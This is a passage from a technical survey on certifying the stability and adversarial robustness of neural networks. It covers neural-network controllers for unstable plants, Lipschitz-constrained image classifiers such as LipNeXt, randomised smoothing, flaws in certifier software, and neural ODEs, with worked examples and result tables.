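These results cover impressively deep networks, but the networks are narrow, and in every test the rest of the loop is stable without the network. The proofs therefore show that adding the network does not make a stable loop unstable. Certifying a network that must stabilize an unstable plant is harder.

### A pendulum that falls without its controller

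No controller with limited force can return an unstable plant to rest from every state, so the proof has to be local. Consider x_next = 1.2x + 0.6f(x), where f is the two-neuron network that returns −x, limited to the range from −1 to 1. For |x| up to 3, the ratio of f(x) to x lies between −1 and −1/3. Each step then multiplies x by a factor between 0.6 and 1, which is below 1 whenever |x| is below 3. When |x| is above 3, the control is too weak and |x| grows. "Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers" uses local constraints of this sort on the neurons, centred on the resting state. These constraints become looser as the region widens, which limits how large a region one can certify.

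*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measures how restrictive the constraints are. The plant is an inverted pendulum of 0.15 kg and half a metre, whose motor is just strong enough to hold it horizontal. A disturbance of up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque acts on the pendulum. The controller is a recurrent network with eight neurons. The goal is to find the largest set of starting states from which the pendulum provably stays inside the set and the gain from the disturbance to its motion is at most 100. The paper reports the area of this set in the plane of angle (in radians) and angular velocity (in radians per second).

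| Proof method and training | Certified area | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | 0.16 | 2 seconds |
| Branch and bound, same controller and same V | 8.2 | 9 minutes |
| Branch and bound, trained V | 10.8 | 36 minutes |
| Branch and bound, trained V and controller | 12.5 | 32 minutes |

For scale, an ellipse of area 0.16 could reach 0.2 radians (11 degrees) and 0.25 radians per second, and one of area 12.5 could reach 1.5 radians (86 degrees) and 2.65 radians per second.

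Branch and bound works with the actual formulas for the sine in the pendulum's equation, the torque limit and the neurons. The program α,β-CROWN divides the set of states into boxes and computes a guaranteed lower bound, in each box, on the quantity that must stay positive. If the bound for a box is inconclusive, the program divides that box further. To train the controller and V, Junnarkar and colleagues used the projected gradient attack, which is also used to make adversarial images. The attack searches for states where the conditions of the proof fail, and training then corrects the controller and V at those states.

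The certified area grew 78-fold, but a factor of 51 came from changing the method of proof while keeping the same controller and V. The quadratic constraints were therefore far too conservative for this loop. The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the constraints on the neurons, because quadratic constraints also replaced the sine and the torque limit. When Junnarkar and colleagues instead let the actuator's output deviate from its command by up to 25% and required only stability, the area rose from 0.80 to 6.0 with the new method of proof and to 8.1 after training. They still used a quadratic constraint for the uncertain actuator, because it has no formula that branch and bound could use.

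Even a stable toy loop can fail the test. Placing the two-neuron network f in the stable one-number loop gives x_next = 0.5x + 0.6f(x). The slope of f is never positive, so two runs always approach each other. But the neuron inequalities allow the output of the neuron with the negative output weight to change while the other neuron's output stays constant. In that case f would rise with slope 1 and the difference between the runs would grow by a factor of 1.1, so no choice of P and weights can prove this loop stable.

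Branch and bound avoids such losses, but the computation it needs grows with the number of dimensions. Junnarkar and colleagues' system had four state variables, two for the pendulum and two for the controller's memory. Halving a box in every dimension gives 16 boxes when there are four dimensions and more than a million when there are twenty. The analysis with quadratic constraints took two seconds, so the method remains useful as a first test and for plants with many variables.

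### Controllers that are stable for every setting of their parameters

A controller that is checked only after training may fail the check. An engineer can instead build the matrix condition into the controller. As a simple case, the system x_next = ax is stable if a lies between −1 and 1. If the engineer writes a = tanh(θ) and trains θ, the system is stable for every value of θ, so ordinary gradient training needs no extra constraint.

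The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) applies this idea to a network with memory. It connects a linear system to a layer of neurons. The neurons may also feed one another, so their outputs at each step are the solution of an equation, hence the word "equilibrium". A formula converts any list of parameters into weights that satisfy a matrix condition. This condition guarantees contraction and, if the designer wishes, a chosen limit on the incremental gain.

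A stable controller can still destabilise a plant, so Barbara and colleagues combine the REN with a construction that Youla and Kučera introduced for linear systems in the 1970s. The construction starts with a conventional base controller that already stabilises the plant. An observer runs alongside the plant; it is a model that receives the same control signal and predicts the next measurement. The REN receives only the prediction error and adds a correction to the base controller's output.

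The reason this works is easiest to see for a plant x_next = ax + u + d whose state is measured exactly. The observer computes

x̂_next = ax̂ + u + l(x − x̂),

where l is a number that the designer chooses. Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives, for the surprise s = x − x̂,

s_next = (a − l)s + d.

The control u cancels because the observer predicts its effect, so the REN's output doesn't change the prediction error that the REN receives as input. With a = 1.2 and l = 0.9, the plant is unstable, but the prediction error is multiplied by 0.3 at each step and so decays to zero. The REN is then no longer part of a feedback loop, and a stable REN can't destabilise the whole system.

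Barbara and colleagues show that, for linear plants, every contracting REN-like component with a finite incremental gain gives a loop that is also contracting and has a finite incremental gain. They also show that every controller that achieves such a loop can be written in this form. Both results hold for nonlinear plants if the controller measures the full state and has an exact model.

For nonlinear plants with incomplete measurements, disturbances can break the guarantee. Barbara and colleagues give a counterexample in which the plant is x_next = 0.5|x| + u + d and the observer is a copy of it without d. The added control is 2.5 − 5s when that is negative, and zero otherwise, where s is the surprise. Each part is contracting and has a finite gain, but the absolute value prevents u from cancelling out of the surprise, so the added control affects later surprises. With d fixed at 2, a run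 that starts with x = 0 and x̂ = −1 settles near x = −1.4, while one that starts with x = −1 and x̂ = 0 eventually cycles through x values of about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. For such plants, they prove a weaker property: the distance between runs with the same known inputs eventually stays within a bound proportional to the largest disturbance.

### Tests against unconstrained controllers

Barbara and colleagues first compared their controller, the Youla-REN, with a "residual" design, in which a REN receives the measurements directly instead of the surprises. They trained both on 100-second simulations of a well-known linear problem in which the best controllers lie close to unstable ones. The Youla-REN improved smoothly until its performance was nearly optimal. The residual controllers never came close to that performance, and some that looked stable for 100 seconds became unstable in longer tests.

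In another task the cost function favored small control signals and did not account for stability, so the policy with the lowest cost would have been to do nothing and let the plant's state diverge. The Youla-REN reduced the cost well below the base controller's and kept the system stable.

The guarantee depends on the model. If the plant's true coefficient is a + δ, the surprise becomes

s_next = (a − l)s + δx + d.

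Since x depends on the control, the REN is back in a feedback loop, and its gain has to be small enough to satisfy the small-gain theorem. Barbara and colleagues tested this case on a linear model of a cart that balances a pole, with a pole mass anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kg. They filtered the surprises and limited the REN's gain accordingly. The controller was stable over the whole range and performed about as well as a conventional controller designed for the exact mass.

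A residual controller built on an LSTM, a common recurrent network without stability constraints, did well for most pole masses but was unstable for light poles. Networks that learned the whole task without a base controller didn't reliably find a stable solution. The best LSTMs among them performed about as well as the Youla-REN after many more rounds of training, but the best-performing one became unstable in a test longer than the training simulations.

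Part of the Youla-REN's advantage in these comparisons comes from its designers' knowledge, which gave it a stabilising base controller and a good observer. The networks that learned from scratch had neither. The residual controllers are a fairer comparison because they started from the same base controller, but their learned part received the raw measurements instead of the surprises. All the tests were simulations of plants with two to four state variables. Solving the REN's equation at every step can be slow for larger controllers, and the REN's parameter formula makes it hard to include convolutions, the layers that most image networks use.

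## Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant, and what they certify

A formula can keep a recurrent controller stable for every setting of its parameters, and similar formulas can fix the Lipschitz constant L of an image classifier before training begins. Computing the certificate m/(√2 L) then takes a single run of the network to find the margin m. Most designers choose L = 1, which loses nothing because only the ratio m/L affects robustness.

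Since the layers' constants multiply, a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every layer does. Biases and ReLU never enlarge a difference, so it is enough to use weight matrices that never lengthen a vector. Dividing each matrix by the largest factor by which it stretches any vector achieves this, but it shrinks the other directions too. After this division, a matrix that stretched one direction by 10 and another by 1 multiplies them by 1 and 0.1. If the weaker directions of three such layers line up, a difference along them becomes a thousand times smaller, and any margin that depends on it nearly vanishes. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

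### One orthogonal matrix by hand

The Cayley transform turns any square matrix θ into an orthogonal one. Subtract from θ its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) and call the result B. Then compute

W = (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is.

Suppose θ is a 2×2 matrix whose lower left entry exceeds its upper right entry by 1. Then B has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and I + B/2 has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). The inverse of I − B/2 has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Multiplying the last two matrices gives W, with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

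If the layer's input changes by (a, b), its output changes by (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The squared length of this is

(0.36 + 0.64)a² + (0.64 + 0.36)b² + (0.96 − 0.96)ab = a² + b²,

so W preserves length. It rotates the change by 53 degrees, and other values of θ give other angles. Luo and colleagues note that the formula misses some orthogonal matrices, namely those that exactly reverse some direction, such as mirror reflections.

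### A penalty, a formula or a different optimiser

Cisse and colleagues introduced the penalty method in 2017 and called the resulting models Parseval networks. As Brau and colleagues describe it, training minimises the usual loss plus, for each weight matrix W, a penalty of β/2 times the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. If W is a single number w and β is ½, a gradient step of size ½ on the penalty alone replaces w with w(1 + ½(1 − w²)). Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

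In practice, the classification loss keeps pulling W away from orthogonality during training, so W ends up only approximately orthogonal. If a vector passes through 32 layers and each stretches it by 1%, L is about 1.37, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 is 37% too large.

A formula that produces only orthogonal matrices avoids this error. Training changes θ freely, and the program computes W from θ. Convolutions need an extra step because their weight matrices are huge. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate small matrix for each spatial frequency, and the Cayley transform can make each of these unitary, the complex equivalent of orthogonal. At every training step, the program has to evaluate the formula and, for convolutions, two Fourier transforms per layer.

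Some formulas cover a whole layer, including its activation function. One design, called CPL, computes

x − (2/|W|²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where |W| is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector and σ is ReLU. The inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0, which LipSDP uses for each neuron, is enough to show that this layer never enlarges a difference. Let two inputs differ by e. The neurons' inputs then differ by v = We and their outputs by some list w, so the layer's outputs differ by e − (2/|W|²)Wᵀw. The squared length of this difference is at most

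|e|² − (4/|W|²) Σ wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ),

and the sum is never negative. The SLL layer has the same structure, but it replaces |W|², which is expensive to compute, with one easily computed number per neuron. A Sandwich layer computes Aᵀσ(Bx + b) and takes both A and B from a single Cayley formula.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to a weight matrix W. If W is a two-by-two rotation, a step of size 0.03 along the tangent to the circle of rotations makes W lengthen every vector by 0.045%, and a thousand such steps would make it lengthen them by more than half. The LipNeXt optimiser instead multiplies W by a small rotation, exp(A), where A equals minus its own transpose. For small steps it approximates exp(A) by I + A + A²/2. At an angle of 0.03, this approximation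 stretches vectors by only one part in ten million. These errors still add up, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

The optimiser works on square matrices, not convolutions, so LipNeXt needs another way to combine information from neighbouring positions. It shifts some of the channels (the numbers computed at each position) by one place up, down, left or right. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem: if a convolution acts on one channel at a time and preserves every length, its kernel has a single nonzero weight, 1 or −1, which makes it a shift (up to sign). They state the theorem for all kernels, but it holds for the small ones in common use and fails for some others. For example, on a row of four pixels that wraps around, the weights −½, ½, ½ and ½ also preserve every length. In tests on CIFAR-10, shifting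 a quarter of the channels gave 85.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures, against 62.2% with no shifts and 79.0% with every channel shifted.

### Why attention has no finite constant

Transformers combine information across positions with attention instead of convolutions or shifts. An attention layer receives a list of vectors called tokens, for instance one for each patch of an image, and replaces each token with a weighted average of all of them. Softmax computes the weights from dot products between tokens. The input therefore affects the output through both the tokens and their weights.

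Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that the slope of a dot-product self-attention layer has no upper limit. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, as with the tokens x, s and −s. At x = 0, all the first token's dot products are zero, so the three weights are equal and its output is the average of the tokens, 0. As x rises from 0, the output initially rises at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is the variance of the tokens plus one third. This slope is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, where raising x from 0 to 0.001 moves the output by about 6.7. Since s can be any number, no finite Lipschitz constant L holds for every input.

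The slope of attention has a limit if the tokens are bounded. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that attention is 1-Lipschitz in its queries, keys and values (the vectors from which it computes the dot products and the averages) if these vectors all have norm 1. Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a negative squared distance and use the same matrix for queries and keys. This gives a finite constant for tokens of any size, but their L2 bound grows faster than the square root of the number of tokens. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

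### Which functions these networks can represent

Limiting every layer might exclude useful classifiers as well as unstable ones. For example, the absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The obvious ReLU network for it is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two layers can stretch a vector by √2. If we divide both layers by √2 to limit each one to 1, the network computes |x|/2 instead of |x|.

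Deeper networks of plain ReLU layers can do somewhat better, but none with this limit computes |x| exactly. To keep a slope of size 1, every neuron that carries part of the change has to be on. The slope of |x| has size 1 on both sides of zero, so these neurons would have to be on for both, and the network would then compute a straight line.

The GroupSort activation function avoids the problem by dividing a layer's values into groups and sorting each group, which keeps every value. If one layer turns x into x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a second layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines them into exactly |x|. Neither layer increases the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt applies the absolute value directly to three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

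*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) proves that GroupSort networks can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output when the weights are limited in the L-infinity norm. The proof uses a general theorem about families of 1-Lipschitz functions that meet two conditions. First, the family must contain the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two of its members. Second, for any two points and any two values that differ by no more than the distance between the points, some member must take those values at those points. Such a family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well. GroupSort helps meet the first condition because sorting two values gives their maximum and minimum. The paper left open the case of weights limited in the L2 norm, which most certificates use.

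ReLU works too if the layers are residual, meaning that they add a correction to their input. With W = 1 and b = 0, the CPL layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that networks of such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, in the L2 measure. The first theorem puts no separate limit on the first matrix, which makes these networks awkward to train. The second theorem limits every layer and keeps the width fixed, so ordinary software can train them.

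Brau and colleagues call the case of several outputs unknown, whereas Murari and colleagues report that they have extended their first theorem to it. The question matters little for certificates, because a classifier can use a separate 1-Lipschitz score for each class, although the margin must then be divided by 2 instead of √2. Networks of this kind could therefore approximate the classifier of Yang and colleagues, which is accurate and stable if classes lie far apart. The theorems don't give the size such a network would need or a way to train it.

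### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still have tiny margins, so the loss function has to reward large ones. A picture counts towards certified robust accuracy at radius ε only if its margin m, the score of the right class minus the highest other score, is more than √2 ε. A hinge loss equals √2 ε − m when m is below this threshold and zero otherwise.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss, depends on the softmax probability of the right class, and at its usual scale it works badly for these networks. The CIFAR-10 picture with a certificate of 0.24 had a margin of about 0.34. If all nine other classes tie for second place, that margin gives the right class a probability of only 13.5%. Much of the training then goes into such pictures, although their certificates may already be large enough. Dividing the scores by 0.05, a divisor called the temperature, before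 applying the softmax raises the probability to 99%. A higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Designers also subtract an offset, often √2 ε, from the score of the right class during training, so that it has to lead by at least that much.

Leino and colleagues' GloRo method adds a "not certified" class whose score is the highest rival score plus √2 Lε. A picture is certified at radius ε exactly when this class doesn't win. LipNeXt uses a variant called EMMA, which adjusts the required lead for each picture and requires the largest lead over the rival that is currently closest. Each of these losses is set for a particular radius, so a network trained for large changes will usually be less accurate on unaltered pictures.

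### What LipNeXt certifies

Hu and colleagues compare networks at three L2 radii: 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). The table gives percentages of the CIFAR-10 test images. Some networks also trained on generated images. BRO, the best earlier network in that group, builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections.

| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Accuracy, unaltered | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
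|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRO | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

LipNeXt's gains are smaller at larger radii. With generated pictures, it beats BRO by 5.5 points on unaltered pictures but by only 1.3 at the largest radius, and it has more than seven times as many parameters. Without generated pictures, SLL certifies more than LipNeXt at the largest radius, although it is much less accurate on unaltered pictures. More data helps all of these networks. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

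On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with 2 billion parameters labels 57.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and certifies 41.2% at radius 36/255. The best earlier network, which also used generated pictures, certified 40.7%. A separate LipNeXt model, trained for radius 1, labels 41.0% of unaltered pictures correctly and certifies 22.4%, while an earlier network certified 14.2%. No Lipschitz network published by early December 2026 appears to have done better.

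These radii are small for photographs. A change of L2 size 36/255 can alter one pixel value by 36 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph by less than a tenth of a step each. A radius of 1 allows a change of about two thirds of a step to every value. The changes that made a network label photographs as ostriches had an average L2 size of about 2.5, well outside both radii.

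### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's smoothed classifier takes a majority vote over noisy copies of a picture, and its designer can also choose its Lipschitz constant. The noise on each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and p is the probability that the underlying network, called the base classifier, labels a noisy copy "cat". Certifying the label requires a limit on how far p can fall when the picture changes by r.

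Changing the picture by r shifts the cloud of noisy copies by r. This makes some copies more likely and others less likely. The ratio of new to old likelihood depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of r, and it increases with that distance. Of all base classifiers with the same p, the one that loses the most "cat" votes therefore gives other labels to the copies farthest in that direction, so its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to r.

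If this flat boundary is at distance d from the picture, then p = Φ(d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell-curve variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Moving the picture a distance |r| straight towards the boundary reduces d by |r|, so Φ⁻¹(p), which equals d/σ, falls by |r|/σ. For any other base classifier, a move of the same length lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most this much, so Φ⁻¹(p) is a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, even if the base classifier is extremely unstable.

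Now let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(p_A) falls by |r|/σ while Φ⁻¹(p_B) rises by the same amount. The label therefore stays the same as long as

|r| < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the certified radius is 1.16.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate them from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, typically 99.9%. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the radius would rise only to about 1.9. Hu and colleagues object that even a small chance of a false certificate is unacceptable where security is critical, and that the computation required has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test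 pictures or fewer.

Smoothing nevertheless certifies a much larger share of ImageNet images. The 2019 version certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, more than LipNeXt certifies at the smaller radius of 0.14. Later versions first remove noise from each copy with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes this approach as state of the art. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports producing certificates nearly ten times faster.

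Sampling time matters most when a system has to respond quickly. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, built Lipschitz networks that label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road or pedestrian. Each pixel's label has its own certified radius. To flip several labels, an attacker has to change several sets of scores at once, so the squared radii add up. If 100 pixels each have a radius of 0.1, flipping all of them takes a change of L2 size 1 or more. To find the largest number of labels that an attack of a given size could flip, the program adds up the squared radii, starting with the smallest. Certifying a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image took less than 0.1 seconds, and the whole process was about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

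### Attacks, exact verification and incompatible figures

Adversarial training offers the weakest guarantee of these methods but has the most impressive result on CIFAR-10. Brau and colleagues report a best empirical robust accuracy of 74% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. This figure is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy. The network was trained on 300 million generated pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers extrapolate that accuracy would level off at around 90%, which would take about a billion times as much computation.

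Exact verification can determine whether an ordinary network, including an adversarially trained one, is stable at a particular picture. For any fixed choice of which ReLU neurons are on, the network is linear, and a program can check exactly whether the label can change. But 50 neurons that could be on or off allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, and for a small network they can return either a proof of stability or an adversarial example. Massena and colleagues note that the segmentation networks in even the leading verification competitions are simple and have fewer than a million parameters.

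| Method | What it promises | Work per picture | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no proof | one run of the network | 74% under attack (CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255) |
| Randomised smoothing | a certificate for the smoothed classifier that holds with high probability | thousands of runs or more | 49% certified (ImageNet, L2 0.5) |
| Exact verification | a proof or a counterexample | exponential in the worst case | depends on the network |
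| Lipschitz network | a certificate that always holds, apart from rounding errors | one run | 55.8% certified (CIFAR-10, L2 0.42) |

The two CIFAR-10 figures in the table, 74% and 55.8%, are for different sets of changes, so they don't show which network is harder to fool. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, about four times LipNeXt's largest radius of 0.42. A certificate at that radius covers changes to every value only up to about two brightness steps. It also covers a change of 108 steps to a single value, which the L-infinity limit of eight steps excludes.

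### Certifiers that gave false certificates

A certificate is a theorem about a network, but the program that computes it can be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published GloRo software. In their most dramatic demonstration, they trained an ordinary network on MNIST, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next. This leaves the scores and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged, yet the software reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test digits the software had certified.

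This error came from a mistake in the code, not from rounding. To find how far a matrix can stretch a vector, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, rescaling it to length 1 each time. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds one billionth to the length before dividing. When the weights are tiny, this addition is larger than the length, so the estimated Lipschitz constant is much too small. The program also certified any picture whose scores were all equal, although such a picture lies exactly on the decision boundary.

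The third flaw does come from rounding. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, rounded the computed Lipschitz constant to zero, so the software certified every picture at every radius.

Even correct code for this method would not be safe, because its estimates approach the true value from below. If the program stops early, the constant is too small, so the certificate is too large. Tobler and colleagues used a method whose estimates approach the true value from above, did the arithmetic with exact fractions, and had a computer check a proof that the whole program was correct. Bounding the constant of a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours, and the network's certified robust accuracy was only 0.22 points below the figure from the unverified software.

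Their proof still assumes that the network itself computes with exact numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running in floating point has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding makes its output change in small jumps and two almost equal inputs can fall on opposite sides of a jump. For three normally trained networks, the false certificates Murray found had radii of at most about two millionths, and a search at the usual radii found none.

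Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding such a large number rounds away the last digits of the original outputs. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within that radius that the network labelled differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates.

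Murray fixes this by calculating how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius and requiring the margin to cover that amount as well. The check takes milliseconds per picture and lowers certified accuracy only slightly on most of the networks tested. It works only for fully connected ReLU networks, so it doesn't cover LipNeXt. LipNeXt also trains with 16-bit numbers, which are much coarser than the 32-bit numbers in these experiments.

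### Wrong labels and ordinary changes

A certificate can be sound even when the network's label is wrong. Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had certificates at radius 0.141 for 46.12% of the test pictures, but only 35.95% of the test pictures were both certified and correctly labelled. More than a fifth of the certificates were therefore for wrong labels. A user can't tell which ones, because the calculation doesn't use the correct label.

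Certificates for small L2 changes also leave out many harmless everyday changes. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by ten steps is barely noticeable, but it has an L2 size of 2.2, five times LipNeXt's largest radius. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can produce an even larger L2 change. If the picture contains one vertical edge, with values 0.5 apart on its two sides, the shift changes 96 values by 0.5 each, an L2 distance of 4.9. Small rotations also move edges this way.

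Certifying a network against rotations or changes in lighting requires a measure that counts them as small, such as the angle of rotation. Text classification, where pixel distances don't apply, offers a precedent. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who bound how much a single edit to the text can change each layer's output, and so certify that the label stays the same after a given number of edits.

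## Treating the layers as a dynamical system

Lipschitz networks limit how far each layer can stretch a difference. Another approach treats all the layers together as one system that evolves in time, so that the stability theory of springs and aircraft applies to the network itself. It suits residual networks such as ResNet-56. In its simplest form, a residual layer turns a list of numbers z into

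z + σ(Az + b),

where A holds the weights, b the biases, and σ is the activation function.

Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate a differential equation dz/dt = f(z), repeatedly replaces z with z + h f(z), where h is a short time step. A residual layer has the same form, with σ(Az + b) in place of h f(z). Depth then plays the role of time, and the input image is the starting state. An adversarial change disturbs the starting state, and stability theory can determine whether the disturbance grows or fades through the layers. The designers of residual networks wanted to make very deep networks trainable and, as Ehrhardt and colleagues note, were not thinking of differential equations.

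A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the sequence of layers with the differential equation dz/dt = f(z), where f is a trained network. A numerical solver starts from the input and follows the equation up to a fixed time T. The state z has the same number of entries throughout, so designers add ordinary layers wherever that number has to change.

TisODE, an early neural ODE meant to resist attacks, relied on the fact that trajectories of such an equation never cross. Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, object that trajectories can move far apart without crossing. TisODE also kept f close to zero, but an equation with f = 0 only keeps each disturbance at its original size.

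### Flows that never enlarge a difference

A gradient flow on a convex function guarantees that two states never move further apart. The flow follows dz/dt = −∇V(z), where ∇V is the gradient of the function V, so the state always moves downhill on V. V is convex if its slope along any straight line never decreases. Let e be the difference between two states, and g the difference between the gradients of V at those states. The squared distance |e|² changes at the rate −2g·e, which is never positive because convexity makes g·e zero or positive. This is the one-sided Lipschitz condition with a constant of 0.

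A network takes finite steps, which can spoil the guarantee. After one Euler step the difference is e − hg, and its squared length is

|e|² − 2h g·e + h²|g|².

If h is large, the last term can outweigh the middle one. But if ∇V has Lipschitz constant M, a theorem of convex analysis says that g·e is at least |g|²/M. The squared length is then at most

|e|² − h(2/M − h)|g|²,

which doesn't exceed |e|² as long as h is at most 2/M.

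If z is a single number and V = z²/2, then M is 1 and each step of size h multiplies z by 1 − h. A step of 0.5 halves every distance, and a step of 2 preserves distances but reverses the sign of z. A step of 3 doubles every distance, although the true flow shrinks them all.

To get a trainable layer, Ehrhardt and colleagues let V be half the sum of the squares of ReLU(Az + b). One Euler step then gives

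z − h Aᵀ ReLU(Az + b),

and M is |A|², the square of the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The layer never enlarges a difference if h is at most 2/|A|². With the largest permitted step, this is the CPL layer, for which the inequality for single neurons gave the same result.

During training, Ehrhardt and colleagues fix the total time of each block and divide it into as many equal steps as the limit on step size requires. With a total time of 1 and |A| = 3, steps can be at most 0.222 long, so the block needs five steps of 0.2. They estimate |A| from below, as the GloRo software does, so the steps can be too long. An estimate of 2.8 would allow four steps of 0.25, and each could stretch a difference by 25%.

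Some stable flows become unstable under Euler's method at every step size. A frictionless spring with position x and momentum p follows dx/dt = p and dp/dt = −x, which keeps the distance between any two motions constant. An Euler step of size h multiplies the squared distance by 1 + h², so twelve steps of size 1 enlarge every difference 64 times. A modified Euler method, which uses the new position when it updates the momentum, avoids this unbounded growth. Networks built this way are often called stable too, because they are guaranteed not to shrink differences in at least one direction. This keeps the training signal from vanishing, but robustness requires a limit on growth.

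### A small test, and a proof against a weak attacker

Ehrhardt and colleagues compared their non-expansive network with an ordinary residual network on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They trained both on 30,000 unaltered pictures, and both labelled 88% to 89% of 1,000 test pictures correctly. They attacked both networks with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at eight L2 sizes below 1. A size of 1 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about nine brightness steps. The non-expansive network kept more of its accuracy.

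The limit on stretching is proven, but the advantage in accuracy was measured against one attack on an easy set of images. Ehrhardt and colleagues expect a similar gain in robustness on harder images, but usually with a larger loss of ordinary accuracy.

A proof can also cover too weak an attacker. In *Connecting Lyapunov Control Theory to Adversarial Attacks*, Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019) treat each layer as a passive system, roughly one that can't give out more energy than it takes in. From this they derive a bound on how far the output can move, but only for an attacker who adds the same amount to every input value, which brightens or darkens a picture uniformly. They chose this attacker to show how the tools work. If half the weights in a weighted sum of pixel values are 0.01 and the other half are −0.01, uniform brightening leaves the sum unchanged, but brightening the pixels with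 positive weights and darkening the rest can still shift it a long way.

### One resting state for every picture

Non-expansiveness keeps differences from growing at any depth. Asymptotic stability, which describes long-run behaviour, suits a classifier less well. As Ehrhardt and colleagues point out, a contracting system whose equation doesn't change with time has exactly one resting state, and every trajectory converges to it. If the picture only sets the starting state, a network that ran long enough would give every picture the same output. *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems* (Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues, 2022) studies networks applied repeatedly to their own output. Such a network settles in this way if every weight matrix shrinks all vectors and the activation function never enlarges a difference. This behaviour is useful for modelling a plant that comes to rest, but in a classifier,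 fifty layers that each shrink differences by 10% would leave about 0.5% of the difference between a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog.

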